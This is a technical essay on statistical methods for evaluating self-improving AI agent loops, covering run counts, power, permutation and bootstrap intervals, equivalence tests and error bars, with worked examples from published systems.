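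*SD-Search* compares two ways of using reinforcement learning to teach a model to search for information, with five seeds each. The new method answered 42.8% of questions correctly on average and the older one 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The paper calls the gap consistent but does not claim statistical significance, because five seeds is a modest sample. It could have claimed significance, because five runs are enough when the gap is three standard deviations. A t-test on these figures gives a p-value below 0.01.

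Some training runs vary even less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per condition, and found standard deviations of about half a point or less for a model with 32 billion parameters and up to about one point for a model with 7 billion. With only three seeds, though, a measured standard deviation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of 3.

Results are less stable in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a small language model across several subjects. Over three training seeds, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but the largest were 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in programming. With a standard deviation of 6.9, the 95% interval for the mean extends 17 points in each direction. One agent, Claude Code, raised the model's programming score from 65.0 to 70.5 (standard deviation 1.7) but lowered its mathematics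 score from 65.3 to 58.7 (standard deviation 5.6). Only the programming change is clearly distinguishable from noise, even though the mathematics change was larger.

Advice on single runs has become more specific, though not always better. *What Broke & Why* sensibly accepts one seed for a measurement such as a program's speed but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning. It also argues that one seed can be enough if results within the run are stable, for example when a score changes little across sampling temperatures. But such stability reflects only the evaluation variance, so the variance between runs remains unknown.

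These papers are too few to show what is typical, but they report the spread between seeds and discuss what it means. Judging by Chen and colleagues' census, self-improvement research falls short of this standard.

### What carries over to self-improvement

The most obvious similarity is that runs take a lot of compute. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the full Atari benchmark take over 1,000 days of GPU time, and that researchers respond by running fewer seeds. Patterson and colleagues reject this as an excuse. They argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research rather than draw conclusions about rats from it.

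They do accept single expensive runs as demonstrations that something is possible. It is fair to treat the DGM's single run on SWE-bench this way, since it showed that a loop can reach 50%.

Self-improvement loops are also likely to have skewed or two-peaked results. In ZayxShawn's experiment, greedy loops occasionally accepted a very harmful change, the same pattern as DQN's rare failures. If one loop in 20 collapses, three runs have an 86% chance of showing no collapse. If one loop in ten finds an edit that greatly improves results, three runs will miss it 73% of the time, and a laboratory that sees it may mistake a lucky run for the method's normal behaviour.

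The problem of untuned baselines applies most directly to the frozen-improver control. Developers normally tune their prompts, budgets and selection rules on the loop in which the improver can change. They then freeze the improver and rerun the loop with the same settings, although other settings might suit the frozen version better. Patterson and colleagues list this among common errors in ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a system to measure its contribution. For a fair control, the developers would have as many attempts to tune the frozen loop as they had with the free one, and would use new runs for the final comparison.

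### Where the comparison breaks down

Reinforcement learning's remedies for small samples depend partly on the structure of its benchmarks. On Atari 100k, an algorithm starts from scratch on each of the 26 games, so five runs per game produce 130 separately trained agents. Luck in one game is independent of luck in another, and much of it cancels when researchers combine scores across games. A self-improvement run usually produces a single agent, so an early accident can affect its scores on every task.

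Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for scores combined over 26 Atari games were reasonably accurate with five to ten runs per game. Intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games even 30 were too few. A self-improvement loop resembles a single game, however many tasks its benchmark contains. A laboratory could combine results across many separate domains by running the loop from the start in each, but it would have to pay for every run.

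Reinforcement learning researchers can set every seed in their own software, while a self-improvement laboratory cannot fix the responses of a hosted language model, but setting seeds gives only limited control over randomness. When Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the scores of matching runs were only weakly correlated, because parallel calculations on GPUs are not perfectly repeatable. Even perfect repeatability would not remove the need for runs with different seeds, since their purpose is to show how results vary by chance.

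Seeds are still useful for pairing. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and its environment, so that two algorithms can face the same starting positions even if they use random numbers differently. A self-improvement experiment can give both arms the same tasks and starting agent, but it cannot match the randomness in their proposals. If the company updates or withdraws the hosted model partway through, the later runs also no longer repeat the earlier ones. If one arm runs after the other, the effect of the model change then can't be separated from the effect of the improver.

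Reinforcement learning studies differ from self-improvement experiments most in the claim being tested. Reinforcement learning researchers asked whether algorithm A produces better agents than algorithm B. The algorithm, which corresponds to the improver in a self-improvement experiment, normally stays the same throughout a run while the agent it trains gets better. Researchers therefore didn't need to ask whether a learning curve rose because the learning process itself was improving.

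A single swap test is the same comparison with two improvers in place of two algorithms, so the lessons about seeds, tuning and skewed results apply directly. If an improver gain were as large as the difference between SAC and TD3, the test would need about 20 runs per arm. Compounding concerns how such gains change over a series of improvers. Detecting growth of the same size in the improver gain would take about 60 runs in each of three arms, by the threefold rule given earlier.

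The field's methods for comparing whole learning curves don't fill this gap either. Colas and colleagues suggest testing for a difference at every evaluation and counting the significant results. For example, a researcher might declare one algorithm better if more than 50 of the last 100 evaluations show a significant difference, using a threshold of 0.025 for each test to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. With enough runs, this method would detect a difference both between two arms that stay 4 points apart and between two arms whose gap grows from 4 points to 19.

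## How many runs are needed?

The number of runs needed depends on how large the effect is relative to the spread between runs, and on how often the experimenter is willing to miss it. A single swap test compares only two arms and needs relatively few runs. Testing whether improver gains grow can take hundreds of times as many.

### The formula for two arms

Suppose each arm has $n$ runs, the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ in both arms, and the arms' true means differ by $\Delta$. The measured difference varies around $\Delta$ with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. It is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

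If $\Delta$ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short of significance. For only 20% to fall short, $\Delta$ must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because 20% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

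Because $d$ is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Raising power from 80% to 90% increases the constant from 15.7 to 21.0. At 80% power, using a one-sided test, which can detect only a better later improver, lowers it from 15.7 to 12.4. Colas and colleagues used a one-sided test in their example with 17 runs per arm and an effect of 0.9. A two-sided test would need 21 runs per arm. A one-sided test is reasonable if the experimenter chooses it in advance and would treat a worse later improver the same as an equally good one.

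The formula also assumes that $\sigma$ is known. When $\sigma$ is estimated from the same runs, the t-test uses a wider margin, and adding one run per arm roughly compensates. An effect of *d* = 1 therefore needs 17 runs per arm, one more than the estimate in *What Broke & Why*. The table uses the exact t-distribution because adding one run is too rough a correction for very small experiments.

| Runs per arm | Smallest *d* detectable with 80% power | Same difference in points, if σ is 4 |
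|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 252 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Few improver gains have been published to compare with these figures. Chen and colleagues describe one from MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improver. They gave identical copies of a starting system to the original improver and the updated improver, with equal budgets. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Detecting this 2.3-point gap would take 17 runs per arm if the standard deviation between runs were also 2.3 points, and 49 if it were 4.

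The same calculation applies to a frozen-improver control. In He's simulations of the DGM on SWE-bench, the middle 90% of final scores spanned 28 points in each arm, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Detecting an 11-point gap, as in the real experiment, would then take 11 runs per arm and cost about $350,000. But the real experiment had only one run per arm, so its gap could easily be larger than the true one. If the true gap were 7 points, the difference between the simulated medians, detecting it would take 25 runs per arm and cost $800,000. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter than for the gap in an earlier experiment.

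Claims about repeatability need a different calculation. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers state what they are estimating, such as the probability that a run produces a gain. Even if every run produces a gain, it takes 14 runs to show with 95% confidence that this probability is above 80%, since $0.8^{14}$ is the first power of 0.8 below 0.05.

### The lowest possible p-value

A permutation test avoids assuming that the scores are normally distributed. It considers every way of dividing the scores between the two arms and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores. Even if every run of the later improver beats every run of the earlier one, swapping the arms gives an equally large difference, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With this few runs, the test cannot reach the 5%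 level however large the effect is.

For paired runs, the test reverses the sign of each pair's difference instead. Five pairs have 32 possible sign patterns, so the p-value cannot go below 2/32, or 0.0625. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired data, has the same limit.

| Runs per arm, or pairs | Lowest p-value, separate arms | Lowest p-value, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
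| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

An experiment can have enough runs to reach p < 0.05 and still be unlikely to do so. With four runs per arm, a two-sided rank test is significant only if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other. If the better arm's worst run scores below only the other arm's best run, the p-value rises to 0.057.

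A t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 with three runs per arm. That p-value depends on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, and six scores are too few to check it.

### Why three pilot runs are too few

To use the formula, an experimenter needs an estimate of $\sigma$, usually from a pilot experiment. If scores are normally distributed, 22% of three-run pilots will give a standard deviation less than half the true one. The experimenter would then believe the effect is more than twice as large, relative to the noise, as it is. If the true *d* is 1 and the pilot makes it look like 2, the experimenter will plan six runs per arm instead of 17, and the power will be about 35%.

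One remedy is to multiply the pilot's standard deviation by a safety factor. With the factors in the table, the product is at least as large as the true standard deviation in 80% of pilots.

| Pilot runs | Chance of estimating less than half the true σ | Safety factor for σ | Resulting increase in planned runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2.1 | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 9% | 1.6 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 times |
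| 20 | under 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.4 times |

The DGM's standard deviation of 2.3 points on Polyglot came from only three runs, so a cautious planner would assume 4.9 points instead. Detecting an improver gain as large as MetaRSI's would then take 72 runs per arm rather than 17.

Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs. For a self-improvement loop, such a pilot could be larger than one arm of the main experiment. The first batch of the main experiment can serve as the pilot instead. The experimenter calculates the spread within each arm, without looking at the difference between the arms, and uses it to update the planned number of runs. The pilot runs then count toward the final result, and a nearly significant difference cannot influence the decision to continue.

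### The AIDE² ignition test

The ignition test compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-engineered agent in the outer loop, using three 50-step runs of each. The final incumbents' grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent, a difference of −0.002.

Interpreting this difference requires an estimate of the spread between runs. Srikanth and colleagues plot the six runs, with a shaded band from the lowest to the highest in each arm, but do not list the final grades. Dividing the width of a three-run band by 1.69 gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The next table covers a range of possible standard deviations.

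Suppose the human-engineered agent raised the grade by 0.03 in 50 steps, and a better improver would raise it by 47% more, the same proportion as in MetaRSI. The improver gain would then be 0.014.

| Standard deviation between runs | 95% interval for the difference | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | Runs per arm needed to detect 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.013 to 0.009 | 0.015 | 4 |
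| 0.010 | −0.025 to 0.021 | 0.031 | 10 |
| 0.020 | −0.047 to 0.043 | 0.061 | 34 |
| 0.030 | −0.070 to 0.066 | 0.092 | 74 |

The main run suggests that a single agent's grade probably has a standard deviation of 0.010 or more. The final grades may vary less, because each is the highest of up to 51 grades, and the maximum of that many noisy scores has only about half the standard deviation of one score. But even with a standard deviation of 0.005, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.015, a fifth of the rise in the entire main run. With a standard deviation of 0.010, it could have missed an improver twice as good as the human-engineered one.

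The two arms may also have differed in speed. The arm with AIDE₄₇ reached its final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the other arm. In a null loop, where all candidates are equally good, the highest of 51 scores is equally likely to come at any step from 0 to 50, so the step of the last acceptance has a standard deviation of about 15. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of 12 steps, and luck alone would produce a gap of 20 steps or more in either direction about 10% of the time.

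This is only a rough comparison, because real loops differ from null loops and the 20 and 40 steps are judgements of when an average curve levelled off. If the true gap were 20 steps and the spread were as large as in a null loop, detecting the gap would take about ten runs per arm.

Srikanth and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion would require more runs and held-out tests of every final agent, which would be prohibitively expensive. The main run took eight days for 99 proposals, so a 50-step run should take about four days. Twenty such runs would take about 80 days one after another, but a laboratory with enough computing power could run them in parallel.

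The test was also hard to pass because it compared AIDE₄₇ with a human-engineered agent that took two years to develop. AIDE₄₇ could equal that agent and still be a much better improver than AIDE₀, the agent from which the main run started. Comparing AIDE₀ with AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop would show whether the loop had made its agents better at improving other agents. The difference between these two is probably larger, so it should take fewer runs to detect.

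### Telling "inconclusive" from "no difference"

A non-significant result can mean that the two improvers are equally good or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions, the data rule out a larger difference, and the experimenter declares the arms equivalent. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side is a one-sided test at the 5% level.

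Suppose the margin for the ignition test is 0.014. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.005, the 90% interval for the difference is −0.011 to 0.007, and the two improvers are equivalent for practical purposes. If the standard deviation is 0.010, the interval is −0.019 to 0.015, which extends past the margin on both sides, so the result is inconclusive. The same two averages are therefore good evidence of practical equivalence only if the standard deviation is below about 0.007.

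Srikanth and colleagues conclude that AIDE₄₇ showed "no obvious degradation" as an improver. That claim concerns only the side of the interval where AIDE₄₇ is worse. With a standard deviation of 0.010, AIDE₄₇ could still be worse by 0.019, more than half of the assumed gain of 0.03.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference as large as the margin. If the improvers are equal, the number of runs per arm is about $17.1/d^2$, where $d$ is now the margin divided by the standard deviation. With a margin of 0.014 and a standard deviation of 0.010, a laboratory would need ten runs per arm for 80% power, or more if there is a small true difference.

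### Why compounding costs more than an improver gain

The test for growing improver gains, introduced earlier, runs three improvers from the same starting agents. If $\bar I_0$, $\bar I_1$ and $\bar I_2$ are the mean held-out scores of their successors, the estimated growth is $\bar I_2-2\bar I_1+\bar I_0$. The middle mean counts twice, so its variance counts four times. The best use of $N$ runs is to give half to the middle improver and a quarter to each of the others. The variance of the growth estimate is then

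$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}.$$

An ordinary swap test with $N$ runs, half in each arm, has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$. Detecting growth as large as the first improver gain therefore takes four times as many runs in total. If the growth is half as large as the gain, it takes 16 times as many. With equal arms in the growth test, these multiples rise to 4.5 and 18.

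The statistician Andrew Gelman has a rule that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect. An interaction is a difference between two differences, such as how much more a drug helps women than men. In a balanced experiment, the estimate of this interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of the drug's average effect. The other factor of four comes from assuming the interaction is half the size of the main effect. The same arithmetic applies to growth in improver gains because it is also a difference between two differences, with the middle improver appearing in both.

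There is no particular reason to expect growth to be half the size of the gain. The next table shows how much the total number of runs depends on the ratio of growth to gain when the first improver gain has *d* = 1.

| Claim | Example of improver gains | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| The improver got better once | 1 | 34 |
| The improver got better twice | 1, then 1 | 66 |
| The gain doubled | 1, then 2 | 128 |
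| The gain grew by half | 1, then 1.5 | 504 |
| The gain grew by a tenth | 1, then 1.1 | about 12,600 |

Showing that improver gains continue takes relatively few runs. It requires two significant differences, one between the first and middle improvers and one between the middle and last. With 22 runs for each of the three improvers, there is about an 80% chance that both will be significant.

Detecting 10% growth from one improver gain to the next, as in the last row of the table, would cost about $280 million at the DGM's $22,000 per run, which is too expensive to be practical. Choosing improvers several generations apart would help, because growth that is small in one generation can add up over ten.

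### Pairing on shared starting agents

Some agents are easier to improve than others. If a swap test uses several starting agents, giving each one to both improvers (pairing) removes this variation from the comparison. Chen and colleagues ask for paired or randomised assignment in such tests. Random assignment prevents a bias towards either improver but doesn't remove the variation.

By the variance formula given earlier for paired runs, if the two scores in a pair have correlation $q$, the number of pairs needed is about

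$$n=\frac{15.7(1-q)}{d^2}+2.$$

If starting agents account for half of the variance between runs, and both improvers benefit equally from an easy one, $q$ is 0.5.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed when *d* = 1 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 12 |

If the paired runs turn out to be uncorrelated, pairing requires only two more runs in total than separate arms. But the last row depends on the differences being normally distributed. With six pairs, the exact test is significant only if the same improver wins every pair. At this effect size, the better improver wins each pair about 94% of the time, so it wins all six only about 70% of the time.

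An improver can also be unusually good or bad at editing a particular starting agent. Pairing does not cancel this variation, so a laboratory that wants a result for starting agents in general needs to test many. If it tests only one, this variation adds no noise, but the conclusion applies only to that agent.

The two arms should also use the same held-out tasks. By the earlier figures for a 60-task benchmark, drawing a separate random set for each arm would add an error of about 7 points to the difference between the arms, and extra runs would not reduce that error.

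### Adding runs by a preset rule

Experimenters raise their false positive rate if they save on expensive runs by starting with a few and adding more until the result is clear. An experimenter who checks the p-value after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, will get false positives about 14% of the time.

A group-sequential test fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter significance threshold at each one. With two equally spaced checks, a threshold of 0.029 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at about 5%. For an effect of *d* = 1, the laboratory could complete ten runs per arm, stop if the p-value is below 0.029, and otherwise add ten more per arm. It would stop at the first check a little less than half the time and use about 15 runs per arm on average, compared with 17 for an ordinary test.

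That is a small saving, and the laboratory must be able to do 20 runs per arm if needed. The saving is larger when the effect is stronger than assumed. If *d* is really 2, the laboratory will almost always stop after ten runs per arm, while a fixed plan would still use 17.

AdaStop, a procedure for comparing reinforcement learning agents, combines group-sequential testing with permutation tests, so it does not assume normal scores. A laboratory could also use the betting tests described earlier for accepting individual changes. It would bet on the later improver in each pair of runs and could check its wealth at any time. If it bet half of its wealth each time, the later improver would have to win at least eight pairs for a significant result.

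Stopping early inflates the estimated effect on average, because an experiment is more likely to stop at the first check when luck has exaggerated the difference. Each batch should contain the same number of runs from both arms, so that a change in the hosted language model affects both equally.

### When results are skewed

The formula can be badly wrong if a few runs are very different from the rest. Suppose the runs of a frozen loop have a standard deviation of 2 points, and letting the improver change leads to a 20-point breakthrough in one run out of ten but makes no difference in the others. The average gain is 2 points, and the standard deviation of the free arm rises to 6.3.

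The average of the two variances gives a *d* of 0.43, for which the standard calculation puts the power of ten runs per arm at about 15%. The actual power of Welch's t-test is about 3%. In 35% of experiments, no run in the free arm has a breakthrough, so the arms look the same. In another 39%, one run does, which raises the arm's mean by 2 points but also raises the standard error of the difference from about 0.9 to 2.2 points, so the difference is still not significant. The difference usually becomes significant only if at least four of the ten runs have breakthroughs, which happens about 1% of the time.

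Simulation avoids this problem. The experimenter specifies a distribution of scores for each arm, draws the planned number of runs from each, and applies the planned test. The share of significant results over several thousand repetitions estimates the power. Repeating the simulation with the same distribution for both arms estimates the false positive rate.

The simulation can draw outcomes with replacement from pilot runs, but then it can include only outcomes that occurred in the pilot. Even a ten-run pilot of this loop would contain no breakthrough 35% of the time. An experimenter who suspects that breakthroughs or collapses are possible should therefore add them to the simulation at several plausible rates, and choose enough runs to give adequate power at every rate.

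## Which interval estimates can be trusted with few runs?

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. A method's coverage is the share of experiments in which its interval actually does. With few runs, some methods for computing 95% intervals have coverage of 85% or less, so their results look more precise than they are.

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value. Measuring it takes a simulation, because the true value is unknown in a single experiment. The analyst chooses a true value, generates thousands of datasets, calculates an interval from each and counts how many contain that value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova did this for language-model benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy and simulated 200 sets of answers for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.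 Even with 100 questions, the usual interval based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

### The mean of five runs

In the ten-run example at the start, the arm with the free improver scored 38, 46, 48, 46 and 42, with a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 4. With five runs, the 95% t interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, which gives 39.0 to 49.0. The multiplier would be 4.30 with three runs and 2.09 with twenty. The interval's coverage is exactly 95% if scores are normally distributed across runs.

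The percentile bootstrap does not assume a particular distribution. It draws five scores at random from the five observed, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After thousands of repetitions, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these means, which here is 40.4 to 46.8.

With five runs, this bootstrap interval is too narrow, only about 0.63 times as wide as the t interval. The resampled means vary as if the standard deviation had been calculated by dividing the sum of squares by five instead of four, which shrinks the interval by a factor of √(4/5), or 0.89. The method also ignores error in the estimated standard deviation, so it effectively uses 1.96 standard errors where the t interval uses 2.78, a further factor of 0.71. From these two factors, Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates a coverage of about 85%.

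| Runs | Coverage of t interval, normal scores | Coverage of percentile bootstrap, normal scores | Bootstrap width relative to t | Coverage of either, rare breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 5 | 95% | 85% | 0.63 | 41% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 0.82 | 65% |
| 20 | 95% | 93% | 0.91 | 88% |

The last column assumes that nine runs in ten end at almost the same score and one in ten ends 20 points higher.

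Sources disagree about the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues recommend it as the default for most comparisons, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "often more robust" than a simple normal interval. Hesterberg considers it backwards to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones. For the mean of a few runs, his view is better supported, because the percentile interval contains the true mean less often than its stated level even when scores are normal. Drawing more resamples does not help, since five different scores allow only 126 distinct ones.

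Hesterberg corrects the interval by using more extreme percentiles of the resampled means, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th with five runs and from the 0.9th to the 99.1st with ten. This helps greatly, but he still finds coverage poor with five runs.

### Skewed and two-peaked results

More elaborate bootstraps are meant to correct for skewness. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) uses the same resampled means as the percentile method but reports different percentiles. It chooses those percentiles using the share of resampled means below the observed mean and how the mean changes when each score is left out in turn. The bootstrap t calculates a t-value for every resample and uses the distribution of those values in place of the standard t table.

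Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, compared these methods on samples of 2 to 20 observations. The table shows his results for ten draws from an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long upper tail.

| Interval | Coverage | Average length (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| t interval | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 |
| Bootstrap t | 94.2% | 1.87 |
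| Owen's beta-weighted bootstrap t | 93.1% | 1.52 |

The standard bootstrap t has the best coverage here, but its intervals are long, and they can be infinite when several scores are tied, as they often are on small benchmarks. Owen's version gives every score some weight in every resample, which keeps the interval finite.

Owen rules out BCa for the mean of a small sample, but *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends it for differences between paired runs and calls it particularly useful when there are few of them. However, a BCa interval cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest observed values. With three pairs whose differences are symmetrically distributed, all three differences fall on the same side of the true mean 25% of the time, so coverage cannot exceed 75%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found better coverage for BCa than for the percentile method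 in all 99 of its tests, which is compatible with Owen's result because BCa can beat the percentile method and still fall well short of 95%.

If scores have a long upper tail, a good interval should extend further above the sample mean than below it. A small sample usually contains too few of the rare high scores, so its mean and standard deviation are both too low.

None of these corrections can help when the sample contains no breakthroughs. For the loop in the first table's last column, this happens in 59% of five-run samples. The five scores are then nearly identical, and every method above gives a narrow interval that misses the true mean.

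Owen cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage showing that no useful interval for the mean can guarantee coverage for every distribution. Benchmark scores have a minimum and a maximum, which makes a guarantee possible, but only with wide intervals or many runs. The simplest such interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, extends 61 points on each side of the mean with five runs and 30 points with twenty. The Bernstein interval, which also uses the observed spread, was the one that contained the true mean in Patterson and colleagues' ten-run example with rare failures. However, it needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between the algorithm in that example and an alternative, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap.

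### The median of five runs

Some self-improvement studies report a median with a 95% bootstrap interval. With five runs, that interval is the range of the results. A resampled median equals the lowest score whenever at least three of the five draws pick that score, which happens 5.8% of the time. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the lower limit is the lowest score. By the same argument, the upper limit is the highest.

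With five runs, the interval extends from the lowest score to the highest, so it misses the true median only if all five scores fall on the same side of the median. The probability of this is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the coverage is 93.75% for any continuous distribution. This is close to 95% only by coincidence. With three runs, the interval is also the full range, but the coverage is 75%. With seven runs, the interval extends from the second-lowest score to the second-highest, and the coverage is 87.5%, lower than with five.

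*MetaShare* (2026), which describes a self-improvement system for agents, acknowledges this property. Its five runs solved 54, 55, 55, 55 and 56 of 60 programming tasks. It reports a median solve rate of 0.917 with an interval of 0.900 to 0.933, the lowest and highest results. Zhang and colleagues also report medians of five runs with bootstrap intervals.

The usual normal interval for the share of runs that succeed fails when every run has the same outcome, because its width is then zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal et al., 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for such yes-or-no data. If five out of five runs produce a gain, the Wilson interval extends from 57% to 100%.

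### Permutation and Bayesian intervals

A permutation test can also produce an interval for the difference between two arms. To test whether the true difference could be 3 points, the analyst subtracts 3 from every score in the better arm and checks whether the test still finds a difference. The interval contains every difference that the test does not reject. For the ten-run example it is −2 to 10, close to the t interval of −1.8 to 9.8. The percentile bootstrap gives −0.8 to 8.0.

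The interval's coverage is at least 95% if the better improver raises every run's score by the same amount, whatever the distribution of scores. Coverage may be lower if the improver instead produces an occasional breakthrough. With three runs per arm, the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, so the test cannot reject any effect size and the interval is infinite. An infinite interval is unhelpful but correct, because three runs per arm can show very little without an assumption about the distribution. Five runs per arm are enough for a finite interval, unless they are analyzed as five pairs.

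A Bayesian hierarchical model adds to the variance model given earlier a prior, which is a statement of which values were plausible before the experiment. It gives a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability given the data, the model and the prior.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small or clustered benchmarks. Their main simulation for independent questions favoured these intervals because it drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the intervals used as their prior. In a real experiment the prior may be wrong, and with few runs it strongly affects the interval. With suitably vague priors and normal scores, the Bayesian interval matches the t interval, which for three runs with a standard deviation of 4 points extends 9.9 points on each side of the mean. A laboratory that was certain from earlier work that the standard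 deviation is 4 could report 4.5 points instead. If the true standard deviation were 8, that shorter interval would cover the true mean only 67% of the time. A less confident prior would reduce coverage less, and by 20 runs the data would largely correct it.

### Agents with scores on many tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers often use a stratified bootstrap, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed for benchmarks with many tasks. If an algorithm has three runs on each of 26 Atari games, the method draws three scores with replacement from each game separately, then averages all 78. The spread of these averages over many repetitions gives the interval (Agarwal and Castro, 2021, *RLiable*).

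Agarwal and colleagues tested percentile bootstrap intervals using 200 real runs of one algorithm on every game. They drew 10,000 small sets of these runs and counted how often the interval from a set contained the score from all 200. The intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Combining many games makes the estimated spread more stable, but with three runs the spread of each game's resampled scores is still only √(2/3) of what it should be. Even with an unlimited number of games, this would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 89%. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) used this method with three runs on each of 56 tasks and 50,000 resamples, but extra resamples don't make the intervals wide enough.

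The method assumes that scores on different games come from separately trained agents. But a self-improvement run normally produces a single agent for all tasks, so its scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the laboratory had tested the agents from the same five free-improver runs on four benchmarks.

| Run | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Benchmark D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
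| 1 | 28 | 32 | 42 | 50 | 38 |
| 2 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 58 | 46 |
| 3 | 36 | 46 | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| 4 | 34 | 42 | 48 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 | 30 | 38 | 48 | 52 | 42 |

The stratified bootstrap might combine run 1's score on benchmark A with run 3's score on benchmark B. Good and bad runs then cancel within a resample, although no real agent had that mix of scores. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole runs, so each run's scores stay together.

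| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified bootstrap | 0.86 | 42.3 to 45.7 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 1.60 | 40.4 to 46.8 |
| t interval on the five run means | 1.79 | 39.0 to 49.0 |

With only five runs, an interval as narrow as the stratified one would contain the true mean about 60% of the time. In general, if a run's scores on $M$ equally noisy tasks have correlation $\rho$, the stratified method understates the standard error by a factor of

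$$\sqrt{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

For 60 tasks and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is 3.6.

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data arose. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) has 27,000 trials from 704 videos and resamples whole videos to preserve the dependence between trials. The equivalent unit in a self-improvement experiment is the complete run.

A bootstrap with several levels can still leave out the most important one, the run. D'Oro and colleagues resample scenarios, configurations and repeated attempts when testing agents that operate mobile apps, and they report under-coverage rates above 50% for methods that treat all attempts as independent. Their method is designed for a finished agent, so a self-improvement experiment would need to add runs as the top level. Averaging over the runs first and then resampling only the tasks would not be enough. *Longer Records,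 Broader Invariance* (2026) points out that this ignores variation between seeds, and it resamples the seeds together with the participants in its data.

The choice of resampling unit can change the ranking of models as well as the error bars. On SWE-bench Verified, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found 13 models in the leading tier when it resampled tasks individually, but only four when it let all the tasks from one code repository vary together. Letting tasks vary together does not always make comparisons less certain, because an effect shared by all the models can cancel out of the differences between them.

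The cluster bootstrap also needs enough clusters. With five runs, it has the same 85% coverage as any percentile interval for a mean, however many tasks each agent attempts. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) resampled five datasets as clusters and warns against taking its narrow intervals as a sign of a large effective sample. For a mean of a few runs, the t interval on the run means is safer. The cluster bootstrap becomes more useful with 20 or more runs, or for quantities with no simple formula.

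### Error bars in published figures

Published plots often show error bars or shaded bands that are not confidence intervals. The next table lists the common kinds, computed from the same five runs, and how often each would contain the true mean if scores were normally distributed.

| Error bar | Limits in the example | 3 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | 42.2 to 45.8 | 58% | 63% | 67% |
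| Mean ± standard deviation | 40 to 48 | 77% | 91% | over 99% |
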